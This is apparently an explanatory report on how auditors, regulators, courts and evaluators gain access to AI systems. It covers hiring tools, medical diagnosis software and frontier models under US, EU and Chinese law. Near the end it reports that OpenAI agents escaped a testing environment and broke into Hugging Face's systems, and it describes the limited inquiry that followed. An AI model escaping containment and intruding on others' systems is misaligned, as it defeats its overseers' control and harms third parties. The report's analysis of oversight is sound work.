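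For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had published a report. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

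The title refers to a problem with interpreting these numbers. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law, doesn't use a covered tool, or has decided that its tool isn't covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

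The published reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. This doesn't show that hiring software is mostly fair, because several auditors told the interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client to risk the city's penalty for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, because a low ratio on the company's website could help someone sue under federal law.

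Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier result because the two studies count different things. The reports in *Null Compliance* contained about 30 ratios each, so many audits can have a low ratio even if low ratios are rare. All the low ratios in the later study involved race, or race and sex together.

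Gerchick and colleagues were more worried about applicants whose race or sex was missing, as some were in 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, they asked what would happen if everyone in the unknown category belonged to one group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and there are *x* unknown applicants, then its true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

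Suppose the CV model also processed 100 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 84/500 = 16.8% to 184/500 = 36.8%. With the men's rate at 30%, the impact ratio would be between 0.56 and 1.23.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the necessary figures could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even the lower figure is a good reason not to treat a published ratio of 0.85 as a clean result.

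The data that auditors did have also had problems. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Where employers had pooled their results, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were reading.

Enforcement was weak for the first two years. The New York State Comptroller audited the city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

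The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would give officials more direct access to the model than the law gives the auditor. By November 2026 the department also had a bigger budget, more staff and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits, but the rule would still not require anyone to give outsiders access to the training data.

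### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

Federal law can lead a reviewer to examine much more of the system, because a low impact ratio is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. Under Title VII, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a "less discriminatory alternative", a practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt.

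The alternative to a written exam might be a different exam, but a machine learning model can have thousands of alternatives. A developer who trains a model several times on the same data with slightly different settings can get versions that are about equally accurate but disagree about individual people. Rawal and colleagues saw something similar in their imitations of Amazon's rankings, which had nearly the same accuracy but different explanations. Some of the developer's versions may also have a better impact ratio than the one the developer chose to sell.

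An expert needs only the existing scores and the applicants' sex to check some alternatives, such as interviewing 300 people instead of 204. But Title VII expressly forbids different cut-offs by sex or race on employment tests, which rules out the simplest fix, a lower cut-off for women. The expert therefore usually has to propose a different model, such as one that ignores gaps in employment or predicts performance in the job instead of who got an interview.

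Either change means fitting the weights again, so the search can require the original training data. The expert would take the licensed CVs and the learning code, set some CVs aside, and train many versions of the model on the rest. The expert would then test each version on the CVs set aside and record its accuracy and impact ratio. Suppose the existing model is right 80% of the time with a ratio of 0.70, and one of the new versions is right 79.5% of the time with a ratio of 0.86. The parties would then argue about whether the lost half-point of accuracy matters to the employer's business.

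An expert could instead train a model on other CVs, perhaps bought from a different job site. The developer would reply, reasonably, that this shows what someone else could have built. Sometimes a small sample of the original data may be enough, as it was in the later study of the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found in healthcare.

Accuracy is also a less neutral standard than it seems. If the employers whose decisions trained the CV model were unfair to women, a fairer model's choices will match theirs less often, so it will appear less accurate.

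### What *Mobley v. Workday* shows about lawsuits

The best-known attempt to bring such a case against a software vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was turned down for all of them. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

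Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. That July, she allowed a revised version to proceed on disparate impact but not on intentional discrimination. She accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated some of the rejection of candidates to its software.

This ruling affects access as well as liability. The parties to a federal lawsuit must give each other evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the case, and Workday is now a party. If Mobley had been able to sue only the employers, most of them would have had no model or training data to hand over, and he would have had to subpoena Workday as a nonparty. Auditors under Local Law 144 face much the same problem, but they have no subpoena power.

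Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has moved slowly. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In July 2025 the judge ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on the AI features of HiredScore, a company it had bought. Nearly two and a half years after Mobley sued, the main rulings had dealt with who could sue, whom they could sue and which products the case covered, but had not decided whether an expert could retrain a model on Workday's data.

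The age claim may also give weak support to that request. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer accused of disparate impact by age can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if it could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way. An expert who wanted the training data to look for less harmful alternatives would have a stronger argument under Mobley's race claim, which Title VII governs.

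Even if a judge grants access, it will cover only one vendor and one dispute. The expert will normally work under a protective order, and if the parties settle, the public may never learn what the expert found. A lawsuit can give an expert deeper access to a system than any audit under Local Law 144, but it is expensive and unpredictable, and it starts after the employer has rejected the applicants.

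### Federal retreat and state laws

Private lawsuits have become more important because the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close their remaining disparate-impact charges. Neither step repealed Title VII's disparate-impact provision, so applicants can still sue. But they have lost an agency that could investigate for free, and few rejected applicants can pay for an expert to retrain a model.

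States have filled some of the gap, mostly with bans, notices and record-keeping. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants and employees that they use it, but it does not require an audit. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years and make their efforts to test for bias relevant when someone brings a claim. Employers therefore have a reason to commission a review, and an expert should have data to examine after a claim, but the regulations don't require employers to give outsiders access before one. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described the state's rules for employers as increasingly complex.

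Colorado passed a more ambitious AI law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using these systems would have had to write impact assessments, which the state's attorney general could have demanded to see. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The narrower replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review of unfavourable decisions. Neither version requires a company to hire an outside auditor.

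In mid-2026, Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported that a Midwestern jurisdiction was considering AI auditing rules that could become the toughest in the country. The proposed rules may address safety rather than discrimination.

### Equality and rights bodies in the EU

EU law also bans discrimination in hiring but does not give rejected applicants the right to see how an employer chose. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman rejected twice for a job could not demand information about the person who got it. The court added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count as evidence when a judge decides whether to presume discrimination. An employer could therefore refuse to explain the CV model's decisions, but would risk a presumption of discrimination by doing so.

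Article 77 of the AI Act gives a stronger right to national public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the equality bodies that handle discrimination complaints. As adopted in 2024, the article lets them request any documentation the Act requires for its listed high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, if they need it to do their job. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone's rights have been infringed, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. The authority must involve the body closely in those tests. The body must keep whatever it learns confidential.

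In the bill that led to the 2026 amendments, the European Commission proposed that rights bodies stop requesting documents directly from companies and instead send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority. The authority would pass on the documents, obtaining them from the company if necessary. This would spare companies from answering several authorities separately and might help a small equality body that has no technical staff, but it would also make that body dependent on another authority's priorities.

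By either route, Article 77 gives narrower access than market surveillance authorities have under Article 74. The documentation describes the training data, including where it came from and how the provider selected it, but doesn't contain the data. An equality body could read that the CV model was trained on CVs from a job site to predict interviews, and this could be enough to make it suspect the choice of target. It would need the market surveillance authority's help to get a count of the CVs from women over fifty.

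Few documents on hiring tools are available under this right yet, because providers don't have to produce them until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Until then, equality bodies have to rely on their ordinary powers of inquiry. A 2024 directive requires member states to give these bodies effective access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred. The deadline for putting it into national law passed in June 2026.

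Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, shows that member states also remain free to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A national parliament could therefore require independent audits of hiring software, with access to the training data. But the provision refers only to "workers", so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover job applicants.

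## When do product-safety and liability laws require outside testing?

Product-safety law can require an outside check before a product is sold, which anti-discrimination law rarely does. In the European Union, the maker of a pacemaker or a lift must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, and for many risky products an independent assessor, called a notified body, must take part. The AI Act extends this system to AI and gives regulators access to data and code once a product is on sale. A new EU directive on liability helps injured people get evidence from the manufacturer.

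Most of this testing will not apply to the CV model, but it will apply to medical diagnosis software. Suppose a company sells clinics a program that examines photographs of moles and advises the doctor whether to refer the patient for suspected melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The program learned from several hundred thousand hospital images, nearly all of fair skin.

### What regulators can demand

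Article 74 of the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see a provider's documentation and datasets first, and source code only as a last resort. Under the article, the authority for the mole program would normally be the one that already polices medical devices.

This order is sensible because the data can show which patients are missing, while reading source code rarely shows what a model will do, as Kleinberg and colleagues pointed out. Oddly, Article 74 doesn't mention the model's weights. These are learned numbers and aren't obviously source code, so even an authority entitled to the source code could face a dispute over white-box access.

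Article 74 may allow more testing than Rawal and colleagues suggest. They read it as normally giving authorities no right to send a model new inputs, but it leaves in force the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019. That regulation lets authorities acquire samples of a product, under a cover identity if necessary, and inspect or reverse-engineer them. Article 74 adds that they can do this remotely. For software that runs on the company's servers, acquiring a sample probably means opening an account and sending in photographs. This gives only black-box access, but a company that can't tell the regulator from its customers will struggle to give the regulator a better model than it gives them. The 2019 regulation also allows authorities to copy documents and data, which Article 74 does not mention.

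### Which systems face a notified body

Most kinds of high-risk system will never be assessed by a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of AI for hiring, education, credit and several other fields check their own systems, so the developer of the CV model could approve its own product. In this procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* calls internal control, the provider confirms that its quality management, technical documentation and development process meet the requirements, and no outsider takes part.

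| System | Who checks it before sale | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Depends on the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Depends on the sector's own law | Mostly outside the AI Act |

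The standards in the table are harmonised standards, technical specifications that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body if they haven't fully applied these standards, or if neither the standards nor equivalent specifications from the Commission exist. Delays to the standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, more companies will face outside review. When the customer is an immigration, asylum or law enforcement authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

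AI in an already regulated product is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component. Even then, the amended Article 43, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms that the manufacturer can still do the assessment itself if the product's own law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements. The mole program probably won't qualify for self-assessment, because EU device law requires a notified body for most diagnostic software.

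Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery follow their own sectors' rules. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text shows that only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them directly. Article 74 is not among them, so its access rules don't cover an AI braking system. The EU intends to write AI requirements into these sectors' laws. For machinery, the 2026 amendments require the Commission to carry over parts of the AI Act, including the requirements on data and documentation but not the reviewers' right to see the datasets. An authority examining a factory robot may therefore have to rely on the 2019 regulation.

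The Commission can extend notified-body checks to hiring and the other self-checked fields without new legislation. It would have to consider how well self-checking works and whether notified bodies can take on more work.

### What a notified body can examine

A provider chooses and pays its notified body, much as an employer in New York chooses its auditor, but a notified body can demand much more. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the technical documentation and gets full access, which can be remote, to the training, validation and testing data it needs for its task. It can also require the provider to supply more evidence or run further tests. The notified body must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

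A notified body can see the trained model and its "relevant parameters", which would include weights, only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. At the final stage of its own access, a market surveillance authority gets the source code instead, which is less useful than the model for most questions about how a system behaves.

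Having to exhaust all other means first could be a problem if the provider is dishonest. Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor who sees only yes-or-no outputs can't detect swapped answers. A notified body with only those outputs would have passed tests and no evidence that they were insufficient. Its best option might be to visit the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests the system, which Annex VII also allows.

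A provider whose system fails because of its training data must retrain the system, not just add a filter or a warning label, before applying for a new assessment. The notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data, which would be hard to do without examining the data closely.

The 2026 amendments widened this access for regulated products, although the EU presented them as a simplification. Under the original Article 43, the only Annex VII rules that applied to these products were those on datasets, tests, the trained model and retraining. The amended version, in the Future of Life Institute's text, adds the rules on quality management, which include access to premises and periodic audits. The notified body could therefore return after the mole program's launch and test it again.

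### Delays and exemptions

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU originally planned to start with hiring and the other listed uses on 2 August 2026, followed by regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay covers only the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements and duties for them. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but it covers the data behind high-risk systems, so an authority probably can't use it to see anyone's training data until the classification rules apply.

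Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, one unit on the market is enough to qualify. A company that lawfully sells one copy of the mole program in July 2028 could keep selling the same version without having to open its training data under the AI Act. The exemption protects software less than it protects lifts, because developers update software often, and retraining a model on new images could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

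Medical devices may leave this system almost entirely. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of EU device law that would relax the classification of certain devices (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). A device in a lower class may not need a notified body, and if it doesn't, its AI would no longer be high-risk. The proposal would also move medical devices into the same group as cars and machinery. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warns of a "sector exit" from the AI Act. The association is not neutral, because its members would lose work, but the concern is reasonable. Notified bodies would lose their right under the AI Act to see the datasets behind a diagnostic program unless device law gave them a new one. The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the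 proposal, but it is not yet law (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*).

### The AI Office and its outside auditors

The Commission itself regulates some AI systems through its AI Office. The AI Office supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It also supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both the model and the system. For example, it would supervise a CV-screening tool that OpenAI built on its own model, but a national authority would supervise the tool if an unrelated company built it on OpenAI's model. The mole program would stay with the national device authority in either case, because AI in regulated products is an exception.

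The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office its own investigative powers, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. The office can ask for documentation, datasets and source code by simple request, which a company may decline, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It can also require them by formal decision, which the company must obey or face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

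Officials can inspect a company remotely or on site, question its staff, seal its records, and "take or obtain in any form copies" of data, so a developer under investigation can't rely on its data staying on its own machines. The AI Office can also order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it. This wording is broad enough to cover running the model, and arguably examining its weights. The office can order the company to keep data too, which could stop a developer from deleting a training set before anyone has examined it.

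The AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it. Unlike in New York, the regulator chooses them. If it finds a breach, it can recover its costs from the company under review. But Article 75a doesn't define independence or give these auditors a right to publish. Information collected under the article may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an auditor who found bias in a hiring tool could not simply pass the evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer.

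The AI Office is also responsible for the pre-sale assessment when a system it oversees needs an outside check. It must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays.

### Evidence after an injury

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defect in their product, even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive replaces a 1985 law on defective products and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

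The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence. Once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, such as a hospital that supplied images. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's preamble, evidence can include documents that the manufacturer must create by compiling information it already holds. A court could therefore ask for a table of error rates by skin tone instead of the images.

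If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product is defective. The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption, but it would probably need the evidence it withheld. The patient would still have to show damage and causation, though the court also presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect.

A claimant can also establish a presumption of defect by showing that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely. This last presumption may matter most for AI, because even after the manufacturer discloses everything it has, the patient can still be unable to explain why the program got one photograph wrong.

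The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive doesn't require a manufacturer to keep its training data. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years, but the documentation only describes the data. The directive also gives the patient's expert no express right to test the model, so whether the expert can do so will depend largely on national court procedure. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that the draft national laws reflected different interpretations of the directive, although the directive is supposed to produce uniform rules.

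The directive offers little to a rejected job applicant because it covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and loss of private data, but not the loss of a chance at a job. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in fault-based claims, which could have included some discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

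### What the US Food and Drug Administration sees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most new diagnostic devices itself, while the EU relies on notified bodies. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has separate procedures for novel devices of low or moderate risk and for the riskiest devices.

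The FDA usually sees a description of the training data, not the data itself. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers describe the data they used to train, tune and test a model, including where it came from, which patients it represents and how experts labelled it. It also recommended that they show the test data is independent of the training data, and report performance for relevant groups of patients. The main evidence is the study of the device's performance. Reviewers can ask for more, including results for individual cases. They could presumably ask for training images too, but applications don't normally include them.

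The AI Act gives a notified body a right to more access to the datasets than an FDA reviewer normally uses, but no notified body has yet used that right on a high-risk system. The FDA has its own statisticians and long experience of device reviews, and the manufacturer can't choose a different agency.

The public record suggests that FDA reviews have not always examined differences between groups. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Wu and colleagues studied 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 of the public summaries reported that the manufacturer had considered performance in demographic subgroups. The FDA may have seen more than it published, so the figure is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what the agency knew.

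In January 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a real device that closely resembles the mole program. It is a handheld AI device that helps primary-care doctors decide whether to refer a suspicious skin lesion. The studies done before sale included few melanomas from some groups, because the disease is rare among them, so the FDA required the manufacturer to test the device further in those groups after launch. Testing after launch gets the device to patients sooner, but doctors use it on people in those groups before anyone knows how well it works for them.

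American and European rules on updates are more alike. Once the FDA approves a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application. Under the AI Act, the provider of a system that keeps learning after sale can make changes it set out in advance without a new assessment.

Injured American patients can ask a court for evidence, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* did, if their case is not dismissed first. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval through the procedure for the highest-risk devices blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route instead, which usually leaves patients free to sue.

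### A program that misses melanomas on dark skin

Suppose the company tests the mole program on photographs of 500 confirmed melanomas, 480 on fair skin and 20 on dark skin. The program catches 456 of the 480 and 14 of the 20. Its sensitivity, the share of real cancers it catches, is 95% on fair skin and 70% on dark skin. The overall figure is

470 / 500 = 94%.

A reviewer who asks only for the overall figure will think the product is good. With the results for each patient, the reviewer can find the gap but not measure it precisely, since the 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 20 runs from about 48% to 85%. If the test had included only five melanomas on dark skin, it could easily have failed to reveal the problem, because even a program with a true sensitivity of 95% would miss at least one of five cancers about 23% of the time.

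A bias audit like New York's could miss the problem because it would compare how often the program refers patients in each group. If the program refers 10% of fair-skinned patients and 9% of dark-skinned patients, the impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the program could be referring many dark-skinned patients with harmless moles while sending others home with cancer. The audit would need to compare the groups' rates of missed cancers, which a safety engineer would also want to know.

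The notified body would be well placed to find this, assuming the AI Act's rules apply and still cover medical devices. It could count how many of the training images show dark skin. Hospitals may not have recorded skin tone, but reviewers can often judge it from the photographs, which is easier than guessing an applicant's sex from a CV. (Article 4a of the Act sets conditions on the provider's own use of sensitive data for this kind of check.) The notified body could then require a larger test on dark skin, or collect images and run the test itself. It would probably not need the weights, because it can measure missed cancers from the program's outputs.

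Research on real programs suggests such a test would be worthwhile. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin-image models on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The models did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and further training on the diverse images closed the gap. This supports the EU's decision to require retraining when data is the cause, though the company would first need to get enough suitable images.

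If the program reaches the market anyway, the device authority could demand the datasets under Article 74, and an equality body could ask that authority for documentation under Article 77. Neither has to wait for an injury, but someone has to suspect a problem first. That can take a long time, as it did with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and don't need AI. They had been in routine use for decades when Sjoding and colleagues reported a racial gap in their accuracy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Among patients whose readings looked acceptable, oxygen was in fact dangerously low in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients, against 3.6% in white patients. In 2013 guidance, the FDA had asked manufacturers to include at least two people with dark skin in their tests, or 15% of participants if that was more.

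A dark-skinned patient whose cancer the program missed could ask a court for the company's results by skin tone. If the company refused, the court would presume a defect. If it produced the figure of 14 out of 20, the patient would have strong evidence that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the company replied that it never measured the difference, the patient could ask for a breakdown of the existing test results, or argue that training almost entirely on fair skin broke the AI Act's requirement for representative data. But the AI Act argument would fail if the company had sold its first copy before August 2028 and left the design unchanged.

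The company could try to avoid all this by labelling the program for fair skin only. A court would consider both the label and any use the company could reasonably have foreseen, and a doctor in a busy clinic may well use the program on everyone.

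## Who tests the most capable general-purpose models, and on what terms?

The mole program and the CV model each do one job, so a reviewer knows roughly what to measure. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can screen CVs, write software or answer questions about chemistry, and other companies build them into products their developers never see. Reviewers of these models mostly look for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, and for signs that a model works against its developer's intentions. They seldom measure how the models treat different groups of people.

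Most outside testing of the most capable general-purpose models happens because the developer agreed to it. EU officials have a legal right to test these models, but California and New York mainly require developers to describe their own safety work.

### What the European Commission can test

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by raising an alert. The Act presumes that a model is one of these most capable models if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

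For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons, but unlike national authorities under Article 74, it does not have to treat source code as a last resort. The wording seems broad enough to cover the model's weights too. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and they must be independent of AI providers. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

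The Commission doesn't have to evaluate any particular model, however. Article 92 also doesn't mention training data, whereas Article 74 expressly gives national authorities access to the datasets behind high-risk systems. For a general-purpose model, the AI Office can require documentation of the data's type and origin and of how the provider selected and cleaned it. The Office can also request any further information it needs to assess compliance, but a provider could argue that this covers only information about the data, not the data itself.

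*AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing audit rules, points out that the Act doesn't require providers of general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor. The closest provision is in the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which gives providers a recognised way to show they comply. Providers that sign the code must send the AI Office a report on each model that includes any results from independent external evaluators or explains why there are none. Under the code, these evaluators should be qualified, have adequate access and resources, and work without interference. A provider doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the provider looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

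By September 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and xAI had signed the chapter on safety and security. The code therefore covers most leading developers, but each still picks its own evaluators.

### The audits that California and New York dropped

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties in that work. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by disclosing that.

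New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is much the same. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act doesn't require an outside audit either.

According to *AI Audits*, SB 53 as a bill would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, with access to all materials the auditor reasonably needed, but an amendment removed the requirement in September 2025. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act also required a yearly audit, with a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The memo links the deletions to lawmakers' wish to get the bills passed. It accepts that the laws are easier to implement and safer for trade secrets without the audits, but no independent party now has to confirm that a developer follows its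 own framework.

Bills introduced in Illinois and Michigan in 2025 would have required developers to hire an auditor every year, give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, and publish the auditor's report within 90 days. Developers could redact the published report, but the state's attorney general could read the full version. The auditor would mainly check whether the developer had followed its own safety protocol, so it would have little reason to ask for training data if the protocol hardly mentioned it.

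The reporting duties are also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in 2026, the law did not require a report.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

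The proposals differ in how directly the government would oversee developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have no federal pass mark to apply. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The regulator would be in a strong position to ask for evidence because the developer couldn't launch without its consent. However, approval at release comes late if the developer's own staff have already been using the model for months.

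The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would probably see the most, including unreleased models and how staff use them. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three appears to be aimed at discrimination. Whether evaluators would have the right to open a training set would depend on how Congress and the new regulator define access.

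### What Chinese inspectors can ask for

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. When officials inspect a service, the provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and how its algorithm works. It must also supply whatever technical and data support the inspection needs. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The measures don't specify whether inspectors may take copies.

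In China, services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment before launch. Under technical guidance issued by the country's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, assessors check a random sample of at least 4,000 training data items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider can do this itself or hire someone else. Unacceptable items include discriminatory material and political content that the government forbids, so a good result partly reflects censorship.

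A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate a common fault. If 4% of the sample is unacceptable, the share in the whole dataset is probably between about 3.4% and 4.6%. It's far too small to find a rare one. LAION-5B contained at least 1,000 abusive images among roughly five billion, so a sample of 4,000 would be expected to include

4,000 × 1,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.0008

of them. An assessor would have less than one chance in a thousand of finding even one of those images this way.

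### The Hugging Face inquiry

Where no law sets the terms, the developer and the reviewer negotiate them. In one of the year's most serious incidents, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, which was very limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

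Three people working for six days isn't much for an incident involving autonomous agents and another company's network. The researchers could not use the main model, so they had less than black-box access to it. They could study evidence of what it had done, but they could not change the conditions slightly and see whether it would do the same thing again. They also had no assurance of access for questions beyond the seven agreed in advance.

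### Negotiating the right to publish

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early, unreleased versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models. The access included the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering.

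In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators, who work inside a company while belonging to another organisation, ongoing access like that of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

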